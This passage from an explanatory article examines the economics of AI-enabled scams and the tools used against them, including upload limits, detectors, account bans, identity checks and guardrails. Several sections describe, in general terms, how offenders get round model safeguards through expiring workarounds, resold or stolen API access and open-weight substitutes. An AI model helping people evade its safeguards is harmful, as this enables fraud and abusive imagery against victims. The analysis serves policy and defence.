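*Clarkesworld*, an American science fiction magazine that pays by the word, closed to submissions on 20 February 2023 after receiving about 500 machine-written stories alongside 700 genuine ones. Its editor, Neil Clarke, thought that most of the senders were following online advice about easy ways to make money and knew little about the magazine. An editor would have rejected nearly all of the machine-written stories, so the senders earned practically nothing, but the magazine still had to read them. It reopened the following month with new checks.

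Since September 2023, Amazon has limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new titles a day. Hardly any honest author would notice, but one account can still publish more than a thousand books a year. An operator who wants to publish more needs more accounts, so the limit's effectiveness depends on how well Amazon's identity checks stop people from opening them.

A shop that displays fake reviews has no payment to withdraw, because the seller of the product pays for them. The shop can still delete reviews or accept them only from verified buyers. American regulators have targeted the people who pay. Since October 2024, a federal rule has banned buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-written ones, with fines of more than $50,000 per violation.

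In another growing scam, a customer sends a retailer a generated photograph of a broken product and asks for a refund. According to the O'Reilly article, no original of such a picture exists online for the retailer to find. But the retailer holds the money and can ask for the product back before paying, though honest customers would then have to mail their products back too.

### Who gets hurt by each tool

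| Tool | How an operator gets round it | Which honest people lose |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to pay for fake activity | Spreads the activity over more songs, accounts and services | Musicians whose songs somebody else's bots played |
| Ending payment for everyone | Works for credit or reputation, or moves to a payer that still pays | Skilled contributors who relied on the money |
| Limiting uploads | Opens more accounts | Small publishers with many titles |
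| Detecting AI content | Uses a generator the detector doesn't know | People whose own work the detector misjudges |

By Deezer's own figures, its detector is unusually accurate, missing about two AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flagging fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. On a busy day, when roughly 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human-made tracks arrive, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag up to nine human-made ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag up to about 3,300 human-made tracks a year. A flagged musician disappears from recommendations, and Deezer may now delete the track if nobody plays it for six months. Deezer applies the label to whole albums to reduce such mistakes. Text detectors have less evidence to use, because prose has none of the inaudible traces that Deezer looks for.

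Upload limits make few mistakes of this kind, since they don't require anyone to judge a work. They suit payers whose honest contributors produce little, such as magazines and bookshops. They would do less against someone like Smith, who needed more songs than any person could write but could have opened a separate account for each of his artist names.

A platform that detects fake activity must still decide who is responsible, which is harder to do fairly. When a distributor accused Smith in 2018, he replied, "This is absolutely wrong and crazy!" A musician whose songs a stranger's bots had played would probably write much the same. Accepting every denial lets fraud run for years, but rejecting them all punishes innocent people who can't prove who hired the bots.

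### Why platforms keep paying

Payers seem to act faster against junk when they bear the burden of it themselves. The curl team and *Clarkesworld* read every submission themselves and earned nothing from the bad ones. *Clarkesworld* closed to submissions within weeks, and curl ended its bounty after about a year of frequent junk reports. A streaming service pays out the same share of its revenue regardless of who receives it. A video platform or advertising network earns a commission on whatever holds people's attention, as Meta does on scam ads, so removing a popular content farm reduces its income.

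Other parties can push in the opposite direction. Record companies license the music that streaming services need, and fake streams reduce their royalties. Advertisers can refuse to appear on certain sites if they find out where their ads are running. Listeners have some influence too, since 41% of streaming users in the Deezer survey wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. Deezer plans to let them do so before the end of 2026.

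Since 2024, Spotify has also charged labels and distributors a fee for each track with blatantly artificial streams. A distributor that earns a few dollars a year from a customer now has a reason to refuse one who uploads thousands of songs by unknown artists. Card networks' fines similarly gave banks a reason to stop serving spam pharmacies.

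## How much can AI developers do by controlling access to their models?

AI developers can make abuse harder, but only slightly for most fraud, because fraudsters can replace a model far more easily than a bank account. Access controls do more against casual abusers, who won't look for a substitute, and against crimes that require the newest models.

Guardrails are the training, filters and account rules a developer uses to stop its model from fulfilling abusive requests. When a model refuses a request, the person misusing it loses time or settles for text that persuades fewer people. When the developer bans an account, that person has to replace it, and if new accounts require an identity check, they also have to pay for an identity each time.

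How much these costs matter depends on the price of a substitute. In the earlier phishing calculation, an email with a 10% click rate brings in about 32 cents and costs about 14 cents, including 4 cents for the model. Model access would have to become more than five times as expensive to wipe out the profit. But the researchers at the German university wrote personalised emails with open-weight models for less than 3 cents each, so a phisher could switch to those models long before the profit disappeared.

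### The trade in model access

Offenders began selling one another access to language models soon after ChatGPT appeared. For *Malla* (2024), Lin and colleagues collected 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. They identified 14 commercial services that offered models for malicious uses. They studied 212 services in total, including public projects, and Hughes and colleagues note that these ran on only eight models.

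Although the 212 services relied on only eight models, blocking access to one of those models may not stop the services that use it, because sellers can change models without telling their customers. The people who admitted that their criminal chatbot was only an "unrestricted ChatGPT" also revealed that it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model that any customer could have downloaded, so no developer could have cut the service off.

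Interest in such products faded after early 2024, and forum users now trade accounts for the mainstream chatbots. Entering this trade seems easy. The security company Sophos saw newcomers to the underground markets offer access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and their posts quickly attracted interest. Prices vary enormously, according to the login software company Okta, Lenhard's *Who Are the Token Brokers?* (2026) and Белый's Russian newspaper report *Код вне доступа* (2026).

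| Offer in 2026 | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions to AI services | 70–90% below the official price | Okta |
| Use of Claude, billed by volume | 5–15% of the official price | Okta |
| Connections to OpenAI's models and Claude, offered to a start-up founder | 40–50% below the official price | Lenhard |
| An account for an AI video service | $40, from a seller with a history of cheating customers | Okta |
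| Claude accounts sold to Russians | Buyers overpay for accounts that may not work | Белый |

Resellers can charge so little because they rarely pay the official price themselves. Their supply includes promotional credits for new customers, credits that start-ups have not used, and stolen logins. The lowest price at which a reseller breaks even is:

lowest price as a share of the official price = cost of getting an account ÷ official value of what customers use before the account closes

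Suppose an account costs the reseller $5 and comes with $100 of credit. If customers use all of it, the reseller can charge as little as 5% of the official price without losing money. If the developer closes the account after $20 of use, that minimum rises to 25%, and if it closes the account after $5, the reseller can't undercut the official price. How quickly the developer detects these accounts therefore matters more than how many it bans.

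Identity checks can raise the cost of opening an account. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would ask some new customers for a government identity document and a live selfie. If each account needed a new identity at the $70 to $100 that romance-baiting crews have paid, reselling $100 of credit at a discount would leave little or no profit. But a crew that takes $3,000 a day from victims could buy a $100 identity every week for about 0.5% of its income.

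Cloud companies also sell access to these models, so the developer isn't always the company that has to act. One reseller that Okta investigated had 881 users and advertised that its supply came from Amazon's promotional credits. Banning accounts on Anthropic's own website would not affect that supply.

Buyers may also get a worse model than they paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 connections from three unofficial sellers, each advertised as a particular model. Eleven failed an identity test based on how the model answers set questions, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On medical exam questions, the sellers' supposed Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 37% right, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the sellers because academics used them, so the results are weak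 evidence about what scammers buy. But a scammer who relies on such a seller risks getting a poor model and losing access to it, since four of the 17 sellers the team identified had closed.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

When people use stolen access to a model, someone else pays for it. In December 2024 Microsoft sued a group it calls Storm-2139, and in February 2025 it named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes how members collected login credentials that customers had accidentally made public and used them to get into AI services. The group then resold the access, with instructions for making harmful images. The Record reports that users made fake intimate images of celebrities.

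Microsoft (2025) bases its amended complaint partly on American racketeering law and partly on Virginia law against interfering with other people's property and contracts, and asks for damages and court orders. A court also let Microsoft seize web domains that the group used, according to Candid.Technology.

The case targeted a supplier of abusive images, and it shows that some people would pay for a closed model even though free image models existed. It is unknown whether the case raised the price of stolen access. Seizing a domain doesn't cancel the stolen credentials, which work until their owner or the provider replaces them. Sellers evidently worry about credentials being replaced, since Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes stolen logins sold with software that checks whether they still work. Credentials that expire quickly would hurt this trade more than a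 lawsuit every few years, though Okta has an interest in recommending them because it sells the tools.

### What the number of bans shows

Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, 1.45 million in the second half and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and its August 2025 and January 2026 editions. The eightfold rise between the last two periods is weak evidence that abuse increased. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve, and a reseller who opens thousands of accounts can inflate the total without defrauding anyone.

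Much of the demand for resold accounts comes from such countries. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who advertise openly and take payment in yuan. Most of their customers presumably want help with programming or office work. Anthropic tightened its rules for companies controlled from unsupported regions in September 2025, which increased demand for resold accounts but also made reselling harder.

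Bans cost the developer money too. Lenta.ru's *Оценен заработок ИИ-компании на заблокированных подписчиках* (2026) reports an estimate by the newspaper Vedomosti that Anthropic earned $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion between January and September 2026 from customers it later blocked. The estimate assumes that these customers supplied 5–7% of Anthropic's revenue. If the estimate is roughly right, Anthropic has a milder version of Meta's conflict of interest over scam ads, but it still banned the customers.

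### Do guardrails limit scale?

Hughes and colleagues think guardrails have limited abuse. From late 2024, forum users complained that workarounds were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some turned to older open-weight models on their own computers, but these were slower and gave worse results. Offenders can't easily build a large automated business on workarounds that they have to replace every few days.

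The forums don't show what would have happened without guardrails, which weakens this argument. The offenders in the study mostly used mainstream products, especially for get-rich-quick schemes and low-level fraud. Some of that work, such as filling blogs with text, looks too ordinary for a guardrail to block. Beginners also did badly with chatbots advertised as unrestricted, so a lack of skill or of any profitable use may explain some of the missing abuse. The evidence is more convincing for images, because people with no skill could make fake nudes when Grok's safeguards were loose.

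### Using prices to measure guardrails

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of fake nudes over time could indicate how well guardrails on image generation work, because people would pay for the images only if making them still took some effort. They cite a 2023 forum advertisement that offered one picture for $1 or 90 for $75. In 2026, ISD found sites that charged 10 to 50 cents an image on credit plans, though many services still started at about $1.

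The lower prices may reflect weaker guardrails, but prices can also fall for other reasons, as a hypothetical breakdown of a $1 image's price shows.

| Part of the price | Starting point | Weaker guardrails | More competition | Cheaper computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 35 cents | 35 cents | 35 cents | 5 cents |
| Getting past guardrails | 35 cents | 5 cents | 35 cents | 35 cents |
| Seller's profit | 30 cents | 30 cents | 0 | 30 cents |
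| Price | $1.00 | 70 cents | 70 cents | 70 cents |

The three changes produce the same price. If computing became cheaper and competition removed the profit at the same time, the price would fall to 75 cents even if the cost of getting past guardrails doubled. Nudify services mostly run on open-weight models, so a closed model's guardrails affect their prices mainly by keeping a rival product off the market.

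Resale prices are also a poor measure of whether a model refuses to help with fraud. One seller offers Claude at a fraction of the official price and another overcharges for it, and the difference seems to come from promotional credits and blocked countries.

The measure would work better if researchers compared what similar sellers charge for a fake nude and for a harmless AI picture of the same size. Cheaper computing would lower both prices, and competition often would too, so if the gap widened just after a developer tightened its guardrails, that would be fairly good evidence that the change had worked. Payment restrictions also widen the gap, because they raise only the price of the abusive image, so researchers would need to know when those restrictions changed. Researchers should include only prices for pictures that sellers deliver. The measure fails when a popular service gives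 abusive images away, because there is no sale to record.

### Scams that look like office work

A guardrail can block a request only if something in it looks abusive, and most of the work behind a scam doesn't. For example, a request to translate "Did you sleep well?" is the same whether it comes from a scammer or a husband working abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably in the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police scams. Its staff used ChatGPT to translate messages, draft internal announcements and keep records of employees' debts and fines. Other requests were more suspicious, such as those for images of forged passports and legal notices.

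The developer can do better by looking at a whole account, or a group of accounts, over time. But even then, OpenAI began its investigation after a tip from WhatsApp, which could see the other end of the conversations. OpenAI banned the accounts and shared information with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI doesn't report whether the network came back or moved to another model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that such groups may use several models at different points in their work, so one company's ban may interrupt only part of it.

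Banning scammers from a product like ChatGPT can make them harder to investigate. If they switch to running an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer has no records of that use to search and pass to the police. Some operators stay with mainstream products even when they have an alternative, such as the Chinese influence operators in OpenAI's June report, who used ChatGPT although open-weight Chinese models were available. OpenAI could not determine why.

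Stricter filters would also refuse people trying to avoid fraud. OpenAI says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A filter that rejected every message resembling a scam could therefore block up to three attempts to identify a scam for each attempt to run one.

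Account bans also hit honest users. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of the appeals. In the previous six months it had reversed about 3.3%. No AI Lockout, a campaign for locked-out users, cites that earlier figure as a sign of how little an appeal achieves. If a tenth of all bans were mistaken, more than a million people would have lost access wrongly. The true number is probably lower, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, but it is at least 42,000.

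### Where access is still a chokepoint

Controlling access to a model can effectively block misuse only where no adequate substitute exists. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded or update their guardrails.

| Abuse | Can developers still cut off the supply? |
|---|---|
| Phishing emails, translation, fake shop pages | No. Open-weight models do this for a few cents or less |
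| Fake nudes from dedicated services | No. Most run on models that anyone can download |
| Fake nudes from a mainstream chatbot, or an app that rents its model | Yes. Casual users would need more skill or have to pay |
| Weeks of scam conversation | Probably not any more |
| Live voice and video impersonation | Unclear. Specialist vendors already sell tools for it |
| Breaking into computer networks | Yes, for some months after each advance |

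In an experiment by Gressel and colleagues, participants trusted a model from early 2025 more than human chat partners. Open-weight models should have become good enough to do the same job since then. Closed models may still be more convenient for a crew that wants to automate thousands of conversations, but that volume of use also gives the developer more to detect.

Hacking for profit is different, because small improvements in a model can determine whether an attack works. An earlier OpenAI model never managed to compromise the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, but a later model did with its safeguards off. If developers can keep criminals from using such a model until open-weight models catch up, companies gain some months to find and fix the flaws it would exploit.
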